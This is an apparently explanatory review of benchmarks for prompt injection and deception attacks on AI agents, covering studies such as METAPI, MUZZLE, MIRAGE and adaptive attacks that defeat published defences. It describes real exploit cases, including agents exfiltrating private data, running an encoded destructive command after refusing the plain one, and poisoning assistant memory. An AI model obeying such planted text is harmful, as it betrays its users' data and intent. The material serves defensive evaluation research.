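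An agent could search each invented internet and open its articles, with up to 100 rounds of tool use. It answered every question ten times with normal search results and ten times with an extra article, which contradicted the true answer, at the top of its first search. One question is about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The planted article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist and calls the lower figure a common mistake.

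With the false article added, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1's from 39.0% to 8.4% and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. Two smaller models got almost everything wrong with or without it. The agents barely investigated further when the article was present, with GPT-5 making 6.61 tool calls per question compared with 6.45 without it, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. People who tried 50 of the questions with the same tools scored 98% without the article and 93% with it, so the evidence needed to answer correctly was available.

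The questions, the true articles and the search engine were the same in both conditions, so the added article caused the drop. A test on the live web could not establish this as firmly. Pages and rankings might change between runs, and nobody has labelled every article as true or false. A model might also answer from memory, and then a correct answer would not show that it had recognised the false article. The researchers would also have had to deceive the public to put a false article at the top of a public search engine's results.

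The experiment does not isolate the effect of the top position. Shah and Ozgur never placed the false article at a lower rank, so some of the damage might have occurred at any rank. They leave that comparison to later work. They also tested deception rather than indirect prompt injection, since the article, like a reviewer's false claim about battery life, contains no instructions for the agent.

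Fixed random seeds and a fixed search method make the study's runs comparable, but Shah and Ozgur have not released the full set of articles, because others could use the same process to mass-produce misinformation. Researchers who want to repeat the study would have to rebuild much of the set from the published description.

### Nine ways in which attacks differ

A controlled experiment only covers the factors that a researcher thinks to vary. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, most of them at Microsoft, drew up a list of nine properties that affect whether a defence can stop an attack. Each has two categories:

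| Property | Simpler to build into a test | Takes more to build |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Number of payloads | One | Several that work together |
| Visibility to the user | Visible | Hidden |
| Readability | Readable as it stands | Needs decoding or translation |
| Condition | Always applies | Applies only if something happens |
| Agent's memory and settings | No lasting change | Lasting change |
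| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only their content |
| User's task | Disrupts it | Lets the agent complete it |

Whether a planted instruction counts as an attack depends on the user and the system as well as on its wording. Suppose a document contains a request to send a finished report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has been hijacked if the user asked for a summary, but the request is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to follow the document's instructions.

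Chang and colleagues applied the list to six attacks that security researchers had publicly demonstrated on deployed systems:

- A public bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub made an agent copy information from the user's private projects into a public one.
- Invisible characters in a trusted add-on for Claude told it to run a command.
- A spreadsheet cell made a command-line assistant encode other people's data in its answer when the user asked about a certain customer. The Mac's terminal program then sent the data out as a network request.
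- A PDF of setup instructions contained a destructive command in encoded form. Claude ran it after refusing the plain version.
- A document about Albert Einstein got Microsoft 365 Copilot to store a lasting malicious rule in its memory once the user had answered a follow-up question.
- Two web pages each gave the coding agent Devin half of an attack that exposed its files to the internet.

The GitHub case is closest to a planted review, since anyone with an account can file a bug report. Each of the six cases has at least one property from the right-hand column of the table. Chang and colleagues chose them for their differences, so they show how varied attacks can be but not which kinds are common. They also support both sides of the argument about realism. Researchers found these attacks by working with real products, but a benchmark maker wanting to test a delayed attack on an agent's memory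 would now have to build one.

### Why a large benchmark can be narrow

Chang and colleagues next classified the attacks in nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and several newer, specialised ones. Most of the attacks were visible, readable, unconditional commands in a single payload that made no lasting change to the agent. Other kinds of attack came mainly from benchmarks built to study them, such as StepJack, which splits an attack across several pieces of content.

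Benchmarks need to test properties in combination, because a defence may handle hidden payloads and delayed payloads but fail when a payload is both. Nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of categories, which makes 144 combinations. Of these, 19 (13%) never occurred in any of the nine benchmarks. Most of the gaps were among the categories in the right-hand column, which take more work to build. When both categories came from that column, 15 of 36 combinations were missing, compared with 4 of the other 108. This count is generous, since a single case in any benchmark is enough for a combination to count as covered.

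The number of attacks in a benchmark reveals little about these gaps. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public contest to attack an email assistant, contains 208,095 different attacks but only four scenarios. The scenario determines the attacker's goal and intended effect, so contestants mostly varied the wording. Similarly, testing a thousand rewordings of a review that asks an agent to tap "Add to Cart" would show which wording works best on that page, but not how the agent would respond to a review that tries to change its memory.

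TRAP has a milder form of the same problem. Korgul and colleagues report a rate of 13% for GPT-5, with a margin of error of 2.6 points calculated as if the 630 cases were independent. But the cases come from 18 tasks with 35 payloads each, and payloads on the same page are likely to succeed or fail together. A different set of 18 tasks could easily change the rate by more than 2.6 points.

### Forty rewritten AgentDojo cases

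Artificial content lets test designers fill such gaps deliberately. Chang and colleagues paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workspace with a randomly chosen attack. GPT-5.6-Terra then rewrote each case so that the attack was conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at changing the content of the agent's actions. Of the rewritten cases, 35 passed an automatic check on the first attempt and the other five within three.

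An agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 original attacks and completed every task. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases, or 7 of 40. Defences that looked equally good on the original cases now produced different results:

| Defence | ASR, original cases | ASR, rewritten cases | User tasks completed, rewritten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data | 0% | 2.5% | 27.5% |
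| DeBERTa, a small detector | 0% | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected text | 0% | 7.5% | 90% |

A fourth defence, MELON, let through 20% of the rewritten attacks, one more than the agent with no defence. The original cases alone gave no reason to prefer any of the four defences on security grounds.

The result shows that a perfect score on old cases can hide weaknesses, but it does not show which change exposed them, because the rewriting altered three properties at once. It could also alter the user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success, and Chang and colleagues warn against reading the difference as a causal effect. In one of their examples of the method, the original attacker wants the agent to email out all the user's files, while the attacker in the "content only" version wants it to add a contact address to its answer. An agent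 might well refuse the first and allow the second because the second is less harmful.

Chang and colleagues also introduced a selection effect by choosing Luna partly because it had resisted every attack in the original cases. Its attack success rate could therefore only stay the same or rise. Two older models provide a partial check. Attack success rose from 5% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 45% for GPT-4o mini, so the rewritten cases were harder for all three models.

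### When a language model writes the test

The strongest objection to this approach is that models wrote the articles in the invented internets and the 40 new AgentDojo cases, and a model's writing tends to repeat the same vocabulary, structure and kinds of argument. A thousand generated reviews may therefore be more alike than a thousand real ones, and an agent built on a related model may find them unusually easy to handle or unusually convincing.

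In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found such habits in translation tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote a test and graded all three models on it. Each model ranked itself first. On average, a model ranked itself between 0.26 and 0.55 places higher than the other two ranked it. Much of this came from biased grading, but a smaller advantage of 0.09 to 0.24 places remained when an independent program did the grading. Each model's texts also resembled one another, even on different topics, although the instructions asked for variety.

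The effect was strong when the models wrote in languages they knew poorly, such as Aymara and Bemba, and small when they wrote in English. This suggests that favouritism between models is a smaller concern for benchmarks with English reviews, but it does not show that the reviews resemble what people write.

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared model-written tests with human-written ones more directly. They had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two human-written reading tests. In one test, 73% of the new questions followed the rules, and in the other, 89% did. But the generated tests were easier for models than the originals and ranked the models differently. A benchmark maker who checks only whether each generated case is valid would miss both problems. Neither study involved attacks, so it is only a guess that model-written payloads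 are also easier to resist than human-written ones.

Shah and Ozgur's results are open to this objection because GPT-5 wrote the articles and all six models they tested come from OpenAI, which developed GPT-5. Comparing GPT-5 with another company's model on these articles would be suspect. The fall in a single model's accuracy is better evidence, since the same generator wrote the true articles and the false one. It would still be worth checking whether a false article written by a person fools GPT-5 as easily.

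### Measuring the quality of generated tests

*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) gives researchers a way to measure concerns about generated content. It scores a generated set of agent tasks on validity, fidelity and diversity by comparing it with a real set. Validity is the share of cases in which the recorded actions or answer accomplish the task. Fidelity is how closely the generated set resembles the real one, and diversity is how much the generated cases differ from one another.

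Each quality has its own measures. One for fidelity compares how often each tool appears in the two sets:

distance = ½ × Σ | p − q |

Here p is a tool's share of all calls in the real set, q is its share in the generated set, and the sum runs over all tools. If real users' tasks led to 60% searches and 40% messages, and the generated tasks led to 90% searches and 10% messages, the distance would be 0.3. The distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no tool in common.

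Wang and colleagues measure diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct cases in a set. If 200 reviews consisted of ten completely unrelated texts with 20 copies of each, the score would be 10. One of the sets they treated as real contains 225 conversations about sightseeing, but its instructions score only 9.8 because so many of the requests are similar.

Improving one of the three qualities can worsen another. Wang and colleagues deleted words from the sightseeing requests and had a model fill in the blanks. As they raised the share of deleted words from 10% to 90%, the diversity score rose from 10.8 to 25.0, but the share of final answers that closely resembled real ones fell from 64% to 24%.

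In another experiment, they removed most of the requests for certain kinds of attraction and then tried to restore the missing variety. Swapping keywords raised diversity from 0.48 to 0.65, close to the original 0.72, but validity dropped from 1.0 to 0.82 because some conversations no longer made sense. In one, a user asked about sport and the assistant offered museums. Generating new conversations with GPT-4o mini worked better, scoring 0.70 for diversity, 0.99 for validity and 0.94 for fidelity. Measuring only diversity would have shown little difference between the two methods.

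The maker of a benchmark with planted reviews could use similar measures to compare generated reviews with a sample from a real shop. Wang and colleagues have not done this. Their "real" sets were existing benchmarks, and their method covers records of tool calls, not agents at work in a running app. A more direct check is to run similar tests on generated and real pages, as the DECEPTICON benchmark of manipulative web designs does. Fidelity is harder to measure for the payloads because it requires a sample of genuine attacks, which is least likely to exist for the rare attacks that make artificial content most useful.

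## The case for realistic tasks and an attacker who adapts

Suppose a benchmark puts a realistic-looking hostile review on a perfect copy of a shopping app. If every test uses the same hostile sentence, a developer can write a filter that deletes it, and the attack success rate falls to zero. But a real attacker whose first review fails will write another one, and the benchmark has only tested the filter on a sentence its developer had already seen.

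People who hold this view want test tasks to be as long and as dependent on outside content as the jobs people really give to agents. They also want an adaptive attacker, who revises the payload after seeing how the agent or its defences respond. In their survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated methods to search for effective payloads, while most tests of defences still relied on hand-written templates.

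### Defences that failed against new wording

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and has time to look for a way round it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences for language models under this assumption. Some of these target prompt injection, and others target users who try to get forbidden answers. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

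Two of the 12 defenses change only the text that the model reads. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted and which is untrusted, and Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside text, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

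MELON, another of the 12, reruns the agent without the user's request. If the agent still proposes the same action, the idea must have come from the outside text, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knew nothing about this method had a 76% success rate, and one who knew all about it had a 95% success rate. Repeated attempts therefore accounted for most of the attacker's success.

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attackers' computing power, and when they attacked filters, they let the attacker see how confident the filter was. They also warn against comparing the rates of different defences, because they used different tests for each. The results show that all these defences can fail, but not how often they would fail against someone with an ordinary account and a few hours.

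### How METAPI turns a capability test into an attack test

Researchers who want realistic tasks don't have to invent them. Benchmarks of what agents can do already contain working apps, long tasks and programs that check the results. Wang and colleagues built METAPI to add attacks to such benchmarks, and they applied it to three:

- AppWorld, where a personal assistant operates nine simulated consumer apps, including a shop, an email service and a payment app.
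- VitaBench, where a customer-service agent handles food deliveries, in-store purchases and travel bookings for a simulated customer.
- Terminal-Bench, where an agent does technical work by typing commands.

The conversion has four stages. METAPI first runs the agent on a task without any attack and records everything the agent reads and does. A language model then reads the record and chooses a place for the payload and a goal for the attacker. Next, an attacker model writes a payload, METAPI tries it on the agent, and the attacker model revises it based on the result, for up to 12 rounds. Finally, METAPI reruns the task from the beginning with the payload in place, sometimes with a defence, and checks whether the attack worked.

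The second stage decides which attacks are plausible. It starts from the actions required by the task that change something, such as sending a payment. A read is necessary if it supplies information for one of those actions and accidental if it doesn't. In one example, the user asks the agent to request dinner money from the friends who haven't paid yet. The agent has to check the payment history, which is a necessary read. It also looks through the user's email, which is an accidental read because it contributes nothing to the requests.

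In the payment history, a note from Stephen shows that he has already paid for dinner, and a note from William is about parking. Stephen is a participant because the agent relies on his entry to decide whom to ask, while William is a bystander whose entry is only in the same list.

### What a candidate or a biller may decide

METAPI allows a bystander's payload to have any malicious goal because a bystander has no proper role in the task. Under the owner-authority rule, a participant's goal counts only if the participant has no right to claim or decide the outcome. The model that generates the attacks checks whether the author could have produced the same outcome by changing something under their own control.

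| What the text does | What its owner may decide | Attack? |
|---|---|---|
| A résumé claims that the candidate is an AI security expert | Candidates may describe their own skills | No |
| A résumé tells the agent to hire the candidate | Candidates don't make hiring decisions | Yes |
| A résumé claims that the HR department has already approved the hire | Candidates can't grant approval | Yes |
| A bill states a higher amount | The biller sets the amount | No |
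| An unrelated email changes the amount the agent pays | The sender has no say over the bill | Yes |

The last two rows have the same effect on the user's bank account and differ only in their author. A benchmark based only on the payment would have to give both the same score.

In a VitaBench case, a customer orders a noodle dish for delivery to their workplace. The restaurant may choose the dish's name, price and description, but the delivery address is the customer's decision. Text planted in the dish's name makes the agent send the meal to another address. The simulated customer questions the new address, but the agent uses it anyway.

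The rule excludes ordinary dishonesty from the attack success rate, which makes the rate easier to interpret but also narrower. A biller who doubles an invoice can cost the user more than many of the attacks that METAPI counts. The rule also depends on a language model's judgement, and METAPI keeps an attack when the automatic check is inconclusive, so some of the cases may break the rule.

### 183 attacks on 107 tasks

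Wang and colleagues picked 50 tasks from each benchmark. Some had no suitable place for a payload, or failed at a later stage, which left 183 attacks on 107 tasks:

| | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 51 | 87 | 45 | 183 |
| Tasks covered | 37 | 46 | 24 | 107 |
| Payload in a participant's text | 22 | 41 | 31 | 94 |
| Payload in a bystander's text | 29 | 46 | 14 | 89 |
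| Alters an action the task requires | 36 | 44 | 24 | 104 |
| Adds a new action | 15 | 43 | 21 | 79 |

In the dinner example, the first kind of attack makes the agent request $300 from a friend who owes $31, and the second makes it send the user's payment password to Stephen. On AppWorld, attacks that altered a required action generally succeeded more often, probably because the agent already intends to use that tool and the attack only has to change a detail. Whether the payload belonged to a participant or a bystander made no consistent difference.

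Many of these attacks resemble the planted battery review. On AppWorld, the payloads are in emails and product listings. The most common target there is the agent's final answer, followed by adding a product to an Amazon basket. Each attack cost between 32 and 39 cents to generate.

The surroundings are less realistic than the tasks. VitaBench payloads have a median length of 480 characters and typically sit in the name of a product or shop, where a real listing form would rarely allow so much text. METAPI checks that the attacker could control the field and that the data stays readable, but it does not check length against a limit. In the published experiments, METAPI also altered only the first matching reply sent to the agent, not the app's own records, so an agent that looked twice could see two versions. METAPI plants only text, so it does not test how agents respond to what they see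 on a screen.

### What eight defences gained and lost

Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 50.0% of cases on AppWorld, 45.9% on VitaBench and 44.4% on Terminal-Bench. Both the agent and the attacker used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a smaller test on AppWorld, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, but still more than 20% of the time against each.

Each cell in the next table shows the attack success rate followed by the agent's average task score on clean runs, both in percent.

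| Defence | How it works | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0 / 82.5 | 45.9 / 96.0 | 44.4 / 82.2 |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request around outside text | 20.8 / 73.6 | 24.7 / 88.8 | 22.2 / 68.9 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 25.0 / 80.4 | 20.0 / 92.6 | 37.8 / 77.8 |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from a fixed exercise | 41.7 / 77.1 | 43.5 / 92.5 | 28.9 / 73.3 |
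| PromptArmor | Uses a language model to delete injected text | 35.4 / 78.0 | 43.5 / 90.5 | 35.6 / 82.2 |
| MELON | Reruns each step without the user's request | 35.4 / 65.1 | 25.9 / 88.5 | 26.7 / 66.7 |
| DRIFT | Plans the allowed actions in advance and checks each one | 22.9 / 70.5 | 18.8 / 83.7 | 8.9 / 68.9 |
| CaMeL | Writes a full plan before reading outside text | 0.0 / 33.7 | Incompatible | 0.0 / 0.0 |
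| Meta-SecAlign | Replaces the agent's model with a specially trained one | 2.1 / 22.9 | 11.8 / 13.6 | Ran out of memory |

No defence combined a low attack success rate with a task score close to the undefended one. Spotlighting came closest on VitaBench, where it more than halved the attack success rate and lowered the task score by 3.4 points, but it stopped very few attacks on Terminal-Bench. DRIFT protected more consistently but lowered the task score by 12 or 13 points on each benchmark. PromptArmor lowered both the task score and the attack success rate only slightly. On VitaBench it prevented two of the 39 attacks that worked without it, a difference too small to mean much in a single run.

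The two lowest attack success rates are misleading because the agents often never reached the payload. CaMeL's agent reached it in at most 20 of 48 cases on AppWorld. On Terminal-Bench, where its attack success rate was 0.0%, it never reached the payload and completed none of the tasks. Meta-SecAlign's agent reached the payload in at most 4 of the 48 AppWorld cases and 28 of the 85 on VitaBench. The attack succeeded in 10 of those 28, or 36%. Meta-SecAlign's model was small, with 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues did not run the same model without the special training, so it is hard to tell how much the training contributed.

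The counting rule may exaggerate other rates. For most attacks, METAPI records a success when the agent requests the harmful action with the right details, even if nothing happens afterwards. Taken literally, this rule counts requests that a defence then blocks. MELON and DRIFT work partly by blocking requests, so some of their recorded failures may be attacks that would have done no harm.

The results may also overstate how well the defences work. METAPI can tune a payload against a particular defence, but in the case studies Wang and colleagues tried the same payload against several defences. If they did this for the whole table, the attacker adapted to the agent and the task but not to each defence, and one who also adapted to each defence could do better.

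### Tasks, attacker or model?

Attacks on agents defended by PromptArmor, MELON, DRIFT and Meta-SecAlign had success rates near zero on AgentDojo, with little loss of usefulness. On AppWorld, attacks got past the first three defenses in 23% to 35% of cases, and Meta-SecAlign's agent could hardly do its job. Wang and colleagues conclude that realistic, adaptive tests are important. But METAPI differs from AgentDojo in its tasks, attacker, model, choice of attack goals and rule for success. Running AgentDojo's fixed template on the new tasks would have shown how much the attacker alone contributed, but the main results don't include such a run.

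Two other benchmarks each change either the tasks or the attacker, but not both. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps AgentDojo's tasks and replaces the fixed template with an attacker who has six rounds to revise the attack. This attacker doesn't know which defence is running or what the user asked for, and learns only how often a payload worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 0.0% to 28.0% against a filter called PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI's detector and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT.

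An attacker can therefore undo much of a defence's apparent success just by adapting, but how much depends on the model. Against PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate rose only to 4.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed template in 0.3% of cases with no defence, so any defence tested on it would have looked excellent.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, do the reverse, keeping AgentDojo's main template and writing 60 new tasks. They point out that an agent can fully plan 91 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks before reading anything. To pay a bill from a file, for example, it opens the file and then sends the money. A defence can do well on such tasks by blocking every step outside the original plan. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first, so a defence loses little by ignoring all outside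 instructions.

Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to change its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Agents protected by PIGuard or ProtectAI's detector completed almost none of the tasks, because the filters could not tell helpful instructions from hostile ones. CaMeL and DRIFT, which rely on an initial plan, also made agents much less useful. Real work surely includes some tasks that can be planned in advance, so a benchmark without any is likely to overstate these losses.

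Together the two benchmarks suggest that METAPI's adaptive attacker mainly raises the attack success rates, while its harder tasks mainly lower the task scores. But the tasks also affect security. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the fixed attack template succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates for the two more precise kinds of request were 63.9% and 43.3%. A shopper who tells an agent to buy whatever the reviews recommend is probably taking a bigger risk than one who names a product.

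Comparisons on a single model can still be misleading. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on Qwen3-4B. Attack success rates against PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign were low under fixed attacks but rose to as much as 50% under adaptive ones. However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases from a "vulnerable subset", so part of the increase could come from choosing easier targets.

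### MUZZLE and the open web

Syros, Rose and colleagues make a similar argument about agents that use a web browser in *MUZZLE*. Their attacker has the access of an ordinary user, who can post comments, messages and profile text, and can also run a website. They test agents on working copies of a code-sharing site, a forum, a classified-ads site and a database tool, where posts go through real forms and appear on real pages.

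MUZZLE runs the agent on its normal task and ranks the places where the agent might read a stranger's text. It then writes a payload for the best place, runs the agent again and, if the attack fails, revises the text or moves to another place. Replies and comments worked best. On the forum, new posts quickly dropped out of view as newer ones appeared, so the agent never saw them. Benchmarks that insert the payload directly into the agent's input can't measure whether the agent would have come across it.

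Syros and colleagues report 44 distinct attacks, but their results add up to 44 successful runs out of 100, so several pursue the same goal on the same site. In the main set, which used GPT-4o, the agent started to pursue the attacker's goal in 43 of 55 runs and completed it in 18. It often returned to the user's task partway through, especially when it was about to delete something. In two runs, a reply to a classified ad led the agent to log in to the separate database tool and delete a table of orders.

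For comparison, Syros and colleagues used the fixed template from WASP, an earlier benchmark whose makers wrote the attacks and chose their positions by hand. MUZZLE's payloads succeeded in 86.7% of 30 runs and the template in 20%. Selection explains part of the gap, because the comparison only covers goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack. The results show how reliable a good payload can be once an attacker has found it, but not how often MUZZLE's search succeeds.

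A smaller experiment separates the effect of an attack's wording from the effect of its position. The attack tried to make the agent add a stranger to a software project, with five runs for each combination of wording and position. In the positions that MUZZLE chose, a plain instruction and the WASP template failed in every run, while a tuned payload succeeded in two of the five. In a fixed position, the title of an issue, every payload failed because it was too long for the field. Five runs are very few, but the failures in the title field support testing in working apps, since a benchmark that skipped the form would have missed the length limit. None of the agents had a dedicated defence, so MUZZLE's results apply only to agents without one.

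### Is this only the worst case?

An attacker who can try repeatedly is stronger than most people who would plant a hostile review. For this reason, *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence, limits its claims to fixed attacks. It describes repeated testing against a particular model as an additional capability that addresses "a distinct question". Its developers tried one adaptive method, but it never received a useful signal to learn from. They did not count this failure as evidence of security, since it may only mean that the search was poor.

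The objection has some force against METAPI, whose attacker model sees the user's exact request and a full record of how the agent normally handles it. Someone posting a malicious review would have neither. Strong models are also still hard to attack. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, an automated search succeeded against GPT-5 only about 5% of the time, compared with 45% against the small model Qwen3-4B. Payloads tuned on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker can't simply develop them on a free model and reuse them against GPT-5.

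But attackers don't need most of what the objection assumes. Ma and colleagues' attacker knew neither the defence nor the request and had six rounds. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial shopping agent, point it at a copy of a product page and see what it does, which removes the need to practise on a different model. Syros and colleagues' attacker does this kind of preparation privately and needs only an ordinary account to post the result. Low rates also add up over repeated attempts. Against GPT-5, the search succeeded at least once in four attempts for 30% of the task pairs. (Four single trials at 5% could reach at most 20%, so the two figures must count trials differently.)

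Attackers also need to find a working payload only once. If one person finds a review that reliably makes a popular agent add a product to the basket, others can copy it onto thousands of pages. Users then face the best payload anyone has found, even if the average attacker could not have written it. In AgentDojo tests, payloads tuned to work across many user requests did at least as well as those tuned to a single request, which makes copying more worrying.

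An adaptive rate therefore estimates how often attacks could succeed after someone has made an effort to get past the defence. It suits a developer deciding whether a defence is safe to rely on. A fixed-attack rate is closer to what happens when people paste in old attack phrases. Defences that stop those attacks have some value, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Neither rate measures how many attackers of each kind there are.

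Defences that restrict what an agent may do, regardless of what it reads, held up better than filters in Ma and colleagues' tests. Attacks against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time for every kind of request. But the attacker in those tests didn't know the rules these defences enforce. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which the attacker knows the rules and tries to forge labels that show where text came from and to trick the user into approving harmful actions. A success rate near zero under those conditions would be much better evidence of security than a low score against AgentDojo's original template.

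## Does it matter whether planted text looks and reads like genuine content?

An attacker who revises a review can change its words but has almost no control over its appearance, because the shopping app sets the typeface, size and spacing of every review. A benchmark maker who edits a screenshot has to imitate that styling and write text that suits the page. If crude text misled agents as often as realistic text, benchmark makers could skip this work.

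MIRAGE, the phone benchmark with the battery-life review, automates both parts of the job. Guo and colleagues also used it to test whether more realistic cases succeed more often.

### How MIRAGE builds a test case

The researchers collected 96 screenshots from ten apps: Facebook, WhatsApp, Amazon, Instagram, Shop, Spotify, Telegram, Temu, TikTok and X. Three programs, called the Localizer, the Generator and the Curator, turned these into 1,111 test cases.

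The Localizer finds places where a stranger could have posted something. A model that reads images proposes regions and labels each by type, such as comment, review, message or photo, and by whether users control it. The Localizer drops regions that users don't control, along with search bars, because their contents aren't stored. Text-recognition software then shrinks each region to fit the words inside it. Finally, another model inspects the regions and can remove, resize or add some, for up to three rounds. The first model proposed 728 regions. The checks added 109 and removed 209, leaving 628, of which 589 appear in the final set.

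The Generator starts by writing a harmless goal for the user, such as opening a certain review. The goal has to point to user-generated content and steer clear of the app's main button. It must also be ambiguous, leaving at least three regions as plausible places to tap, including every region the Localizer marked. (The main text of the paper asks for only one competing region, and the appendix asks for three.)

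A model then writes a payload for one region and one of eleven attack intents. A reviewing model rejects payloads that repeat the user's goal, miss the intent, make no sense or read like an explicit command. After a rejection, the Generator gets up to three new attempts. An image-editing model, gpt-image-2, adds the accepted text to the screenshot in the app's own style.

This review is not very strict. In one case that passed, a pinned Facebook post explicitly instructs readers to swipe right for more team photos. A few payloads are fragments of three to twelve characters, such as "Luxu" or "See", that contain no request.

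The Curator checks each finished image for flaws such as the wrong font size or text that spills out of its box, and sends bad ones back for up to three more attempts. It then balances the collection so that no intent or type of region dominates. Text entry is still the rarest intent, with 47 cases, because few screens have a field to type in.

### Intents matter more than models

Guo and colleagues tested five general-purpose models on all 1,111 cases, but no models trained specifically to operate screens. GPT-4o-mini had the highest attack success rate (ASR) at 30.2%, followed by Qwen3-VL-8B (28.9%), GLM-4.5V (28.6%), Qwen3-VL-30B (25.0%) and Qwen3-VL-32B (23.0%).

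The models are only about seven points apart, while the intents are 64 points apart:

| What the payload tries to cause | Action that counts | Average of five models | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 72% | 88% | 62% |
| Give an answer | Text entry | 42% | 38% | 45% |
| Open an external link | Tap | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| End the task early | End the task | 26% | 17% | 30% |
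| Enable a permission | Tap | 20% | 27% | 8% |
| Enter text in a field | Text entry | 19% | 19% | 15% |
| Swipe | Swipe | 18% | 50% | 8% |
| Tap somewhere else | Tap | 17% | 15% | 13% |
| Follow a user | Tap | 17% | 6% | 15% |
| Press and hold | Tap | 14% | 26% | 10% |
| Go back | Back | 8% | 12% | 6% |

Guo and colleagues suggest that a request to wait reads like ordinary guidance, but real posts rarely give anyone a reason to press the back button. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

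A benchmark's average therefore depends heavily on how many cases of each intent it contains:

ASR = Σ (share of cases with intent i) × (ASR for intent i)

With equal shares, GPT-4o-mini's eleven rates average 30.2%, which matches the published figure. Other mixes give very different results from the same test data:

| Mix of intents | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven in equal shares | 30.2% | 22.4% |
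| All except waiting | 24.4% | 18.4% |
| The five tap intents only | 21.6% | 16.0% |
| Half "tap somewhere else", half early stops | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Half waiting, half the other ten | 56.2% | 40.2% |

So GPT-4o-mini could score 16% or 56% without any change to the model or the payloads. In the fourth row it looks safer than Qwen3-VL-32B, but with about 100 cases per intent, this reversal could be due to chance.

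Giving each attack goal an equal share of the tests is sensible for comparing models, but real attackers would not spread their goals evenly. Few would bother to make an agent wait, which is the easiest goal to achieve and usually one of the least harmful.

The mix of intents may also explain some of the differences between apps. Average rates ranged from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon, which Guo and colleagues attribute to how much of the screen is user-written. But Amazon has just 59 cases, covering seven of the eleven intents. If the missing four are hard ones, Amazon would have a high rate even with an ordinary layout.

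### What happened without each stage

To find out what each program contributes, Guo and colleagues removed it from the benchmark and tested two models. A language model rated the images' realism out of 5.

| Version | Cases | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-VL-32B | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 100 | 33% | 24% | 3.99 |
| Largest block of text instead of the Localizer's choice | 86 | 21% | 12% | 4.01 |
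| A fixed template for each intent instead of the Generator | 424 | 21% | 10% | 3.84 |
| No Curator | 195 | 27% | 16% | 3.87 |

Without the Localizer, the attack success rate fell by 12 points while realism stayed the same, so an attack can get weaker without becoming less realistic. Position probably matters here, as it did when Korgul and colleagues moved payloads around a profile page.

The template result is the closest MIRAGE comes to showing that well-fitted text helps the attacker. Replacing payloads written for the screen with stock phrases reduced attack success by 12 to 14 points. But this version also skipped the final image check, and its realism score fell, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the words and how much from their appearance.

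The Curator's effect may come entirely from the mix of intents. Without the Curator, cases are concentrated in intents that are easy to generate, mostly taps. In the main results, tap intents alone score six to nine points below the full mix, about the same as the six to eight points lost when the Curator is removed. That drop is also small enough to be due to chance. More generally, each version used newly generated cases instead of the same cases with one thing changed.

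### More realistic, but less successful

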